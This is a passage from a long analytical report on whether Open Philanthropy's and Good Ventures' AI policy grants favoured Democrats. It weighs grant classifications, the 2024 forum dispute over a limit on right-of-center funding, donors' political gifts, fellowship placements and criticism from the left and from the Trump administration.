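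The focus on catastrophic risk probably explains part of the gap on both sides. Many progressive groups care more about jobs, discrimination and corporate power, while many libertarian groups oppose new rules on AI. A funder looking for people who want safeguards against the worst outcomes would find few among either. So the absence of progressive groups doesn't show that the funder was balanced. The AI safety field leans left, so even a nonpartisan group drawn from it can have much better contacts among Democrats than among Republicans.

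A page of Open Philanthropy's AI grants running to spring 2025 has 25 entries, none of them to an avowedly conservative or progressive organization. But most of the 25 had nothing to do with US politics, such as $4.1 million for Epoch, which studies trends in AI, $5.4 million for a governance program at Oxford, and several grants for technical benchmarks. Only a handful went to organizations trying to affect US policy, most clearly SeedAI and the Institute for Security and Technology, so the lack of conservative groups among them is weak evidence. The main US policy grantees since 2019 provide stronger evidence, because only one of them is conservative.

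### Classifying the same grants three ways

How much of this money counts as right-of-center depends heavily on the test used. The shares below are shares of about $80.5 million, the total of the awards in the table excluding CSET. CSET is left out because its launch grant would dominate any total.

| Test for "right-of-center" | Groups that pass | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group presents itself as right-of-center | FAI | $1.0 million | 1% |
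| Its head worked for Republican politicians or was one | FAI, SeedAI, CNAS, Wilson Center (2022 grant only) | $19.6 million | 24% |
| As above, or its head worked at right-of-center think tanks | The same, plus Institute for Progress | $28.9 million | 36% |
| Its audience is mainly conservative | FAI | $1.0 million | 1% |
| It has documented dealings with Republicans | FAI, SeedAI, ARI, Technology Policy Fellowship | $10.0 million | 12% |

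FAI appears in every row because all of its leaders come from that side of politics. The other groups appear in only some rows, and the reasons why are more informative than the percentages.

Self-description is the easiest test to apply and possibly the least reliable. Tax law gives charities a reason to call themselves nonpartisan whatever their politics. The American Enterprise Institute, a prominent conservative institution in Washington, calls itself nonpartisan, so this test, applied strictly, would count a grant to it as neutral. Outside descriptions conflict too. Good Ventures called Niskanen a libertarian think tank, but Hewlett Foundation's *Niskanen Center* simply calls it "nonpartisan". R Street is a clearer case, since another funder's summary, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *R Street Institute*, mentions its "center-right thought leaders". Self-description probably undercounts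 the right in general, although it is hard to find a group in the table that hides conservative politics behind a neutral label.

Classifying groups by their leaders' careers gives a much larger share, because careers can show party ties that mission statements don't. SeedAI's founder, Austin Carson, was legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, and then ran the Washington office of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Stanford HAI's *Austin Carson*. Yet in *Written Comments*, submitted to the Senate, he described SeedAI as working to "democratize access to AI technologies and job opportunities", which many progressives could have written.

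The result also depends on the choice of leader. CNAS passes because its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, advised Senator John McCain, a Republican. It would fail if the test used founders instead, because Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell both served in Democratic administrations. CNAS accounts for $13.5 million of the $19.6 million in the second row. The Wilson Center passes for its 2022 grant because its president at the time, Mark Green, was a former Republican congressman. The Institute for Progress passes only the broader version of the test, because Caleb Watney worked at R Street and Mercatus. Watney had also worked at the Democratic-leaning Progressive Policy Institute.

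There are even more Democrats by the same test. Matheny worked in the Biden White House before leading RAND, and Brad Carson served in Congress as a Democrat. RAND, ARI and CRI, which is counted with ARI, account for $32.5 million, or 40% of the total. The careers test therefore supports the idea that the grantees had people from both parties in charge, though more of the money went to groups led by Democrats.

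Having worked for a Republican may not help much in practice, however. Someone who advised McCain in the 2000s has real experience of Republican politics, but many people in the Trump administration are suspicious of that wing of the party. A past job is weak evidence that someone is trusted by their own side, which Teles and his colleagues thought such people need to be.

A group's audience is closer to what the funder needs than the other tests are, but it is the hardest to measure. If any contact with Republicans is enough, nearly every group in the table passes, because federal agencies and congressional committees employ people from both parties. ARI has better evidence than most. According to Longterm Wiki, it helped organize a letter from 260 state lawmakers who opposed a federal ban on state AI rules, and the signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. SeedAI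 sent its Senate comments to two Democrats and two Republicans who were running a series of forums on AI.

Horizon is harder to judge. It places fellows in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks such as RAND and Brookings, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. All fellows who had finished the program stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Muehlhauser said Horizon dealt regularly with Republicans. But a fellow in a Republican office is there to help that office, and may not change anyone's views on AI. It would help to know how many fellows were placed with each party and whether Republican offices ask for more after the first one leaves.

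Whether Open Philanthropy worked across the political spectrum depends on which test is used. It funded people who could talk to Republicans, including some who were Republicans themselves. But it did not spread its AI policy money among organizations with their own standing in different political camps. Only about 1% of the money in the table went to organizations with such standing on the right, or less if CSET is included.

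### An AI model sorts the 2024 grants

During the November 2024 dispute over right-of-center funding, a forum user gave o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, a spreadsheet of every Open Philanthropy grant since January 2024. The user asked whether any of them could meaningfully count as a grant to a right-of-center think tank or organization in the United States. The model found none.

Another participant wondered whether the grants would look any more left-of-center. The first user asked the model what fraction counted as left-of-center policy work, and it classified 11 of 151 grants (about 7%) that way. Those grants were worth $6.4 million of roughly $161.9 million (about 4%).

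The list of eleven grants shows that the sorting was rough. It included two groups that campaign for more housing, a trade association for plant-based foods and a study tour of health projects in Ghana. A participant pointed out that housing reform draws support from both the center-left and the center-right. The model counted the Clinton Health Access Initiative because of its link to a Democratic family, although its grants were for improving global health aid. The model seems to have treated animal welfare and global health as inherently left-wing causes. None of the eleven was an AI grant, but the user who ran the exercise thought some of the AI grants leaned left and deserved a closer look.

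The first question was also about political organizations, while the second was about policy work, a much wider category. Telling the model to apply the same standard doesn't fix that difference. So the comparison of zero with eleven doesn't measure political balance, even for the year it covers.

A complete list for 2024 should also have included the exit grant to FAI, a right-of-center US think tank, which Good Ventures dates to July. All eleven grants the model picked date from January to June, and grants are usually published a few months after they are made, so the FAI grant may not have been on the spreadsheet yet. If it was, the model missed the one clear example of a grant to a right-of-center US group. Someone in the thread offered a right-of-center think tank in Norway as a counterexample, but the first user replied that the claim was about US politics.

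A person who read the grant list and looked up each policy group would have done better than the model, which had little more than names and short descriptions. These can leave out most of what matters, as they did with SeedAI. The exercise was roughly right about conservative grantees, but mainly because there were so few of them.

### What the public record leaves out

The biggest omission from the published grants is money that Open Philanthropy's other donors paid directly to grantees. If Good Ventures was reluctant to fund a conservative group, one of those donors may have done so instead, so the missing grants are more likely than the published ones to have gone to right-of-center groups. Nobody outside the organization can say how many grants are missing, but Muehlhauser reported finding only a few good opportunities, which suggests that the number is not huge.

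Tax filings are little help in tracing Open Philanthropy's support for Horizon. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles such filings, the largest payment Horizon received in 2024 was $7,527,232 from the National Philanthropic Trust, with the stated purpose "HEALTH". Another $3,398,603 came from Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, and the filings don't identify the donors, some of whom may have acted on Open Philanthropy's advice. The only entry that names Open Philanthropy is $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in 2022, although Open Philanthropy had been Horizon's first funder.

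A search for AI grants also misses the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is free to lobby and so could account for some of the most political spending. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* reports a median grant of $200,000 and repeated support for IFP Action, the advocacy affiliate of the Institute for Progress. Filtering the database by AI risk also leaves out the $9.3 million for the Institute for Progress itself, which Open Philanthropy filed under innovation policy. The institute is one of the largest US policy grantees, and its co-founder now runs the funder's US policy grants.

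Open Philanthropy's grant list also differs in places from that of its main donor, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy lists $2,320,000 for Global Shield, which advocates for policies against global catastrophes, while Good Ventures lists $2,170,000. For Good Ancestors, an Australian group, the figures are $580,236 and $523,800. Open Philanthropy says its Good Ancestors figure combines two grants, so Good Ventures may have paid only one of them, with the rest coming from another source. The differences are small, but they confirm that Good Ventures' website isn't a full record of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended.

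Published grant amounts can also change. The July 2022 grant to CNAS first appeared as $4,816,710. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* now gives $5,149,398, with a note that the figure changed in April 2024, so older articles that quote the lower number aren't necessarily wrong.

The database also omits the rare grants that the organization chose not to publish because of political or legal sensitivity, and it doesn't show how grantees pass on or spend money at their own discretion. RAND could have used part of its gifts to hire conservative or progressive scholars, and the database would look the same either way. The cutoff date has a larger effect than either of these gaps. The record includes grants to conservative groups from October 2025 on, so a count that runs into 2026 will include more of them than the table does.

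## Did the main donor rule out right-of-center AI policy groups?

Good Ventures ruled out some right-of-center AI policy groups, as Open Philanthropy confirmed in November 2024. Neither organization seems to have published where the boundary lay. The two people who argued most openly about the exclusion disagreed about how much it mattered.

### The June 2024 cuts

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would no longer expand into new causes by default. Those sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that rapid growth had "stretched us too thin" and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to and had time for. The foundation also said that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the cuts were not a judgment on the value of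 the grantees' work.

The announcement didn't mention politics or name the sub-causes. According to EA Forum's *Good Ventures*, Berger shared it on 14 June with readers interested in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. His one example of work the foundation would not fund was research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. He also warned that staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might take up much of the donors' limited time.

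Outsiders had to infer the rest. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Tremlett (2024) asked affected groups to come forward. The replies came from people working on shrimp, insects and wild animals, and from a program for high-school students. No conservative policy group replied, but this is weak evidence that none had lost funding, because such a group would have had little reason to discuss its finances on an effective altruist forum.

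The small percentages don't help much to answer this question either. Good Ventures gave about $579 million in 2023, so 5% would be about $29 million. FAI received roughly half a million dollars a year, less than a tenth of one percent of that total. Good Ventures could have stopped funding every conservative AI policy group, and its description of the exits would still have been accurate.

### From "even slightly right of center" to "some kinds"

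Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and had lost Good Ventures' support. In a comment that another user reposted in Tremlett's thread on 6 November, he wrote that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He attributed this to Moskovitz, who he said was "very active in the democratic party" and didn't want to be associated with the right. He said policy groups with Open Philanthropy money would therefore avoid working with conservatives for fear of losing all of it. Habryka labeled the comment as speculation based on things he had heard, but he was quite confident of the broad trends.

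Zachary Robinson replied the next day, "This is false." Robinson was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community, and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, so he probably had some knowledge of the matter. But he had left Open Philanthropy before the June cuts, and he offered no evidence.

On 8 November Habryka answered that several people at Open Philanthropy or close to it had described it as very hesitant to fund anything right-coded. He also drafted the reply he thought Robinson should have given, in which Open Philanthropy had a large left-leaning bias but would overcome it in many cases if a grant looked good enough. This was much milder than his original claim. He had already explained that he didn't mean bipartisan work, which Open Philanthropy did fund, and that many of its staff would love to support more groups on the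 right. He attributed the constraint to Moskovitz.

In the list of corrections he posted on 14 November, Muehlhauser said his team regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities to "several funders", but he didn't say whether Good Ventures was one of them. A commenter called Jason noticed the omission and asked whether readers should infer anything from it. Jason didn't object to a donor declining work that conflicted with its values, but he thought that when one funder matters this much to a field, people need to know what it won't support before they plan careers around it.

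Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, replied on 19 November that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, and that they were "pretty far from" what Habryka had described. Someone asked which kinds he meant, but nobody in the thread answered.

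Much of this argument came from treating the adviser and the donor as one organization. Habryka's original sentence was wrong about Open Philanthropy's staff, who had recommended two grants to FAI and were sending other right-of-center proposals to outside donors. It overstated the restriction on Good Ventures' money, though there was a real limit that the funder had not yet acknowledged in public. Muehlhauser's first post was accurate, but Habryka reasonably complained that most readers would have concluded from it that Good Ventures had no substantial objection to right-of-center grants.

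### Where the line lay

Both men accepted that Good Ventures paid for nonpartisan work that reached Republicans. Muehlhauser expected its grantees to do more of this work because Republicans were about to control the White House and both houses of Congress. So the dispute was about groups that were themselves right-of-center.

Habryka thought the limit could reach further than that. He guessed that if a former Horizon fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited Horizon, there was a decent chance its funding would be in jeopardy. He did not think the same was true on the left. His guess is weak evidence, since the event he described had not happened. Grants made after the dispute don't suggest that Republican connections alone were a problem. In March 2025, for instance, Open Philanthropy recommended another grant for SeedAI, whose founder has a Republican background.

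Muehlhauser's wording can be read in at least two ways. He might have meant only "advocacy", in which case a conservative think tank could have received money for research on, say, chip security, but not for a campaign to win over Republican voters. Or the limit might have depended on a group's other positions, so that a libertarian institute was acceptable but a socially conservative one was not. FAI's grants don't show which reading is right, because they covered both research and advocacy.

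Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, described a broader cutoff, listing "Many Republican-leaning think tanks", with FAI as the example, among the things Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. Todd had just recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, so he had seen some of the groups seeking support. But he noted that the categories were his own, not the foundation's. The public record also shows Good Ventures funding only one such think tank, so it is hard to see how it could have stopped funding many. He may have meant that it would no longer consider funding many of them, including some it had never supported.

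I lean toward Muehlhauser on the formal position, since he was the only one of the three who worked with the limit directly. Good Ventures' decision in October 2025 to consider a wider range of right-of-center proposals also fits a partial limit better than a total one. But the difference would have mattered little to a conservative group looking for money. The published record shows no new AI policy grant to a right-of-center group for about fifteen months after FAI's exit grant, as would have happened under a complete ban.

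### A shortage of money or of good proposals?

Good Ventures' unwillingness to pay might not matter much if other donors were willing. Muehlhauser argued that his announcement shouldn't change what people did, since in his experience good right-of-center proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka didn't believe this. He knew of one or two such projects that had eventually found money with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, and he felt its involvement had been "slightly anti-helpful".

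Muehlhauser guessed that in those cases his team hadn't thought the opportunity was great "despite it being right-of-center", a trait he counted in a proposal's favor. The two could look at the same projects and disagree about whether there was a shortage because Muehlhauser was counting proposals that met his team's standard for reducing catastrophic risk. Someone with a different view of what persuades Republicans would have counted differently, and each could honestly say the other had the facts wrong.

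Todd's post, published a month later, offers some evidence for Habryka's side. Todd argued that funding for AI safety had not kept pace with the field's growth, and that donors could therefore find unusually good opportunities in the areas Good Ventures had left. But the post was about AI safety as a whole, and one small category could have a surplus of money despite a general shortage.

Muehlhauser and Habryka argued over whether Good Ventures supplied 95% of the money. Muehlhauser pointed to a large project that other donors had joined. Habryka estimated that outside donors gave the project about $20 million a year, and he gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for raising it, or $10 million. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year, so it would take three projects of that size to bring the outside share to 5%. Habryka offered to bet that Good Ventures' share for 2024, across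 all causes, was above 90%.

This percentage matters less to a conservative think tank than it seems to, because even 5% of $600 million is $30 million, about 60 times what FAI received in a year. Such a group needed a few donors who liked its work and could decide in reasonable time. Open Philanthropy's relationships with those donors were fairly new. Its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes 2024 as the year it began to act at scale on its old ambition of supporting other funders. Right-of-center groups therefore came to depend on outside donors just as Open Philanthropy was learning to work with those donors.

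### What the limit could do to a founder's odds

Suppose, as an invented example, that two founders each want $1 million and Open Philanthropy's staff like both proposals. The first is for a nonpartisan group, and Good Ventures accepts 95% of such recommendations. The second is for a conservative group that Good Ventures won't consider, so it goes to an outside donor who accepts 40%. On average, the first founder can expect $950,000 and the second $400,000. That difference would matter to someone deciding whether to leave a secure job, and to a founder choosing how conservative to make a new group.

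The 95% is roughly in line with Good Ventures' history of paying for nearly everything staff formally recommended. The 40% is a guess, chosen because outside donors turn down most recommendations. But staff can show one proposal to several of them. If each donor has a 40% chance of accepting and they decide independently, the odds improve quickly:

| Who considers the $1 million proposal | Chance that someone funds it | Average funding |
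|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | 95% | $950,000 |
| One outside donor | 40% | $400,000 |
| Two outside donors | 64% | $640,000 |
| Three outside donors | 78% | $784,000 |
| Six outside donors | 95% | $953,000 |

Real donors talk to each other, and a proposal that worries one for political reasons may well worry the next, so their decisions aren't independent. Still, this is how Muehlhauser could say both that the donors turned down most recommendations and that his team had consistently found money for right-of-center work.

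If Muehlhauser was right about the surplus, the gap closes even faster. For example, if outside donors have set aside $5 million for right-of-center AI policy and only three proposals of $1 million each are good enough, they can fund all three and have $2 million left, and the 40% average no longer applies to those proposals. If the donors have set aside only $1 million, two of the three founders get nothing, and Habryka's account is closer to the truth. Muehlhauser's estimate of "millions (maybe tens of millions)" implies the first case, but he didn't name the donors or say what conditions they attached.

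Founders won't respond to a surplus they haven't heard about. This is the best argument for Jason's request for openness, and it suggests Muehlhauser's reply was useful to conservative founders even though he thought it shouldn't affect their plans.

Existing grantees have a different problem, because they could lose funding they already expect. For example, a nonpartisan group might have a 95% chance of getting a $1 million renewal from Good Ventures. If a new conservative project cut that chance to 75%, the group would lose $200,000 on average, so a $200,000 outside grant for the project would only make up the loss. Habryka feared this incentive would polarize the field. The incentive depends on the renewal really being at risk, and he didn't name a policy group that had lost Good Ventures' money because it worked with the right.

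### Why Good Ventures drew a line

Moskovitz discussed his reasons at length in the comments on the June announcement. He has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous (Aceso Under Glass, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, 2025), but many are easy to recognize from their content and the replies. His examples concerned insects, digital minds and the community around LessWrong. They relate to his general approach to giving and don't directly explain the limit on conservative groups, which Muehlhauser disclosed five months later.

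Reputation was clearly part of his reasoning. Moskovitz wrote that some grants harmed the wider movement as well as him and Tuna. But he objected repeatedly when people reduced his position to public relations. He also named "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as resources more finite than capital. He felt responsible for what his money did and didn't want to pay to give a platform to someone he loathed. He had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust others' judgment by default, including Open Philanthropy's.

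One of Moskovitz's examples was political and involved a progressive politician. Many people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, the city's district attorney, but Moskovitz said he hadn't even voted for Boudin. The only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin. He told the story to explain why he couldn't escape blame by giving money to an independent body and letting it choose the grantees. He had once proposed doing that, and staff had persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible anyway. That lesson might make a donor wary of political groups in general, but it wouldn't explain a limit that applied only to the right unless he expected conservative grantees to cause him more trouble.

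He also mentioned "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", which he described as a stressful side project that year. He gave it as an example of a burden he was willing to bear because he believed in the work, and he didn't connect it to any decision about AI policy grants. Fear of retaliation could have led him to keep his distance from conservative groups to avoid drawing attention to them or himself, but it could equally have made him want more friends on the right.

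Habryka's explanation, that Moskovitz avoided the right because of his ties to the Democratic Party, is plausible but rests mainly on private conversations. David Mathers, a commenter in Tremlett's thread, had no objection if Good Ventures declined certain right-wing projects because it thought the ideas were bad, but he would find it "a lot dodgier" if Moskovitz declined projects he considered good in order to keep influence with Democrats. Nothing Moskovitz wrote in the June discussion confirms the second motive. The foundation also had not always avoided conservative institutions. It paid for criminal justice work at the American Conservative Union, though Fox News reported that this support had ended by late 2021.

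That history is at least consistent with Habryka's timing. In the podcast episode, he said that Moskovitz had become more concerned about reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end. Habryka also argued that a project now had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, because staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If so, reputation and lack of time were connected, because a donor too busy to review conservative groups one by one and approve those he was comfortable with would find it easier to exclude them all.

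A more flattering explanation for Good Ventures' limit is that conservative groups do better with conservative donors, but this is unlikely to be the whole reason. It fits Muehlhauser's phrase "the right funder" and his remark that some organizations have more impact when their money comes mainly from elsewhere. Moskovitz also said he wanted other donors to fund the work he was leaving. But a group worried about taking his money could have declined it, and the limit took that choice away from groups that would have accepted.

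FAI is the obvious test case for these explanations because its exit grant came in July 2024, a month after the announcement. The timing fits either a political exit or the ordinary end of a grant made thirteen months earlier. Todd evidently understood the exit as part of the foundation's withdrawal. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant* says only that the money would provide operational support, and no public source shows that the June decision caused the exit.

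## Why did critics see the funding as Democratic?

Critics saw the funding as Democratic mainly because Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of it, is one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. They also pointed to political donations by Open Philanthropy's staff, the careers of people at the groups it funded, and the rules those groups wanted. The political donations are easy to count but are only indirect evidence about the grants. The grantees' policy positions are more direct evidence, but they are much harder to assign to a party. Good Ventures' limit on right-of-center grants would have been the critics' best evidence because it connects the donor's preferences to grant decisions, but critics barely mentioned it in their best-known attacks.

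### The donors' political gifts

In September 2016 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna pledged $20 million to help elect Hillary Clinton. Fortune (2016) reported that $5 million would go to the League of Conservation Voters' election fund and another $5 million to For Our Future, a pro-Democratic group that the investor Tom Steyer had formed with four labor groups.

Moskovitz later gave much more. He gave $51 million for the 2024 election alone, second only to Michael Bloomberg among donors to Democrats, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets cited in GoLocalProv's *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists $46.9 million from Moskovitz to Future Forward, the main super PAC behind Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris. These gifts are in Moskovitz's name, but Tuna signed the 2016 statement with him, and the Daily Caller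 News Foundation reported that both had given overwhelmingly to Democrats.

The donors clearly prefer the Democrats, but many large philanthropists are also partisan donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that 44 of the 100 biggest political donors in the 2024 cycle were major charitable donors too. By August, those 44 had given $104 million more to Republicans and conservative groups than to Democrats and liberal ones. Few people would call all of the group's charitable giving Republican for that reason.

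Open Philanthropy's grants have not always matched the couple's political giving. It first funded the American Conservative Union Foundation four months before the couple pledged to help Clinton, and was still funding it after another presidential election in which Moskovitz backed the Democrat.

The Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy "left-wing billionaire-backed" and cited InfluenceWatch as evidence that the funder donates heavily to left-wing causes. But InfluenceWatch writes in its profile of Open Philanthropy that most of the funder's grants up to September 2020 went to recipients that tended to be politically nonpartisan.

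### Staff gifts to two Democrats

Staff choose the grants, so their politics may matter more than the donors' do. Transformer's *Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving* lists $166,570 in gifts from employees to two Democratic candidates for Congress, with $95,190 going to Alex Bores of New York and $71,380 to Scott Wiener of California. Of the sixteen employees who gave, twelve gave Bores $7,000, the most one person may give a candidate for a primary and general election combined, and eight gave Wiener the same amount.

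Luke Muehlhauser and Trevor Levin, who both worked on US AI policy grants, each gave the maximum to both candidates. Together they gave $28,000, about 17% of the total. The other donors included people in operations, communications and IT, who presumably had little say over which think tanks got money.

In AI policy, Bores is best known as the primary author of New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener for leading the effort to pass SB 53, a California law on transparency from AI developers. Both were running for safely Democratic seats, where their serious competitors were other Democrats. Donations to them could therefore help put an advocate of AI safety in Congress without changing the balance between the parties. A donor who mainly wanted a Democratic House would have done better to give in a swing district.

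Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, builds its tracker from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings and groups donors by the employer they name (*About This Tracker*). This method misses employees who name a different employer, and it can credit a gift to the wrong organization. *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* mentions a donor whose gifts appeared under OpenAI even though the donor had left for Anthropic in 2024. The FEC lists individual donors only once their gifts total $200, so small donations are missing, and its records don't cover gifts in state races. The employee list also omits Moskovitz and Tuna.

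The list also has no gifts to Republicans, or to any Democrat besides Bores and Wiener. Sixteen politically active people probably gave to other candidates too, so the tracker may not cover every campaign. The absence of Republicans is therefore weaker evidence of partisanship than it seems. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main donor, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the total.

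### Horizon, RAND and the people grantees employ

The best-known early criticism was about people placed in government. In 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, which it had effectively created the year before. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat with a plan to license advanced AI.

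The article's main criticism was of hidden influence. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. The Daily Caller News Foundation covered the same story but added the couple's political donations, which gave it a much more partisan frame.

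Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview.

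That is some evidence of selection for interest in catastrophic risk, but not of selection by party. Selecting for that interest could still produce a left-leaning group, because the people who worry most about these risks lean left. Founders Pledge says Horizon has a bipartisan advisory board, which might offset this a little, though a board's makeup doesn't show who applies.

Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from its first funder. Horizon was a separate organization by then, but tax filings compiled by Grantable suggest that it still depended heavily on that funder. Good Ventures supplied $11.8 million, or 39%, of the $30.1 million in grants that the filings record for 2022 to 2024. Another $6.5 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sometimes pays grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. If it was doing so here, the share would rise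 to 61%.

Critics had stronger evidence in RAND's case, because its leading figures on AI, Jason Matheny and senior scientist Jeff Alstott, had both worked in the Biden White House. In April 2023, the month RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for AI research, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations. He asked them to keep it off the public internet and said he had already shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". In December the same newspaper reported that RAND had also helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI.

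RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said that strict guidelines stopped any funder from influencing RAND's analysis, and that Alstott wanted the proposal kept quiet because it wasn't final. RAND's work on the executive order shows that it had influence with a Democratic administration, but RAND exists to advise whoever is in office, and only Democrats were running the executive branch in 2023. A refusal to give Republicans the same help would be better evidence of partisanship. When Alstott testified to a Senate panel that September, Mitt Romney, a Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had deepened his own fear of AI.

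Conservative reporters returned to the subject in November 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* described a "small army of fellows" who sometimes worked on policies that mattered to effective altruists. Many effective altruists want export controls on advanced chips for China, and so do many Republicans.

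The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News, identified Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed work by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Cillian Crosson, who runs the center, replied that fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy. The review didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write a lot about deepfakes and chatbots that harm children, so it couldn't show that the funding had changed the coverage.

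One grant in that article supports the charge better than the fellowships do. In June 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a center-left publication, for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. Unlike most of the AI policy grantees, The Argument is open about its political position. But the grant's stated purpose wasn't AI, though the publication later ran pieces critical of AI companies.

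### What the grantees wanted, and objections from the left

The grantees' proposals are one test of whether the grants promoted Democratic policy, and the clearest example in 2023, licensing, had support from both parties. Licensing would require a company to get the government's permission to work on advanced AI. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee, and Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher whom an earlier grant had specifically supported, also advocated it. In the Senate, it was part of a framework by Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican.

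Some of the funding's sharpest critics were on the left. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that attention to existential danger would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already caused, such as bias, misinformation and weaker privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction". He worried that Congress had a short attention span for technology and might legislate only once.

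The money supported one side of an argument within the Democratic Party. The other side included people who had worked for years on civil rights and consumer protection in AI, so I doubt that the money simply served the party.

Raji and Venkatasubramanian also thought Open Philanthropy was too close to the companies that licensing would affect. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board when the article appeared. Raji predicted that licensing would entrench the few companies that could cope with it.

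Levine answered that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from his own investment back into philanthropy. On licensing, Levine argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller companies. A startup that never builds such a model would avoid the cost, but one trying to catch up with OpenAI would have to go through a licensing process that OpenAI could more easily afford. Which effect is larger depends on where the law sets the threshold and how much a license costs.

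Later debates did not divide clearly along party lines either. Many grantees opposed preemption, which the Trump administration wanted, but slightly more Republicans than Democrats signed the letter against it that ARI helped organize. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Alstott had proposed something similar three years earlier.

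### The Trump administration's charges

In October 2025 the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan argued that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence. Fortune (2025) reported that he also accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Krishnan used the lobby's political leaning to dismiss the whole effort. Muehlhauser had described the field's politics similarly a year before, but saw them as a reason to look for conservative grantees.

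In November, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the larger claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists had manufactured public distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1 billion to a handful of donors. Weiss-Blatt identified Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor.

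The funding is concentrated, which matters when judging how independent these groups are of each other. But Sacks also needed to show that the money had changed public opinion. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the poll can't show what caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. A successful propaganda campaign would presumably have made more people worry about extinction.

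An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential along with unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that the organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work". That fairly describes most of the grantees, but it doesn't really answer Krishnan's point about where the field's allies were.

### Checking the Bull Moose Project's figures

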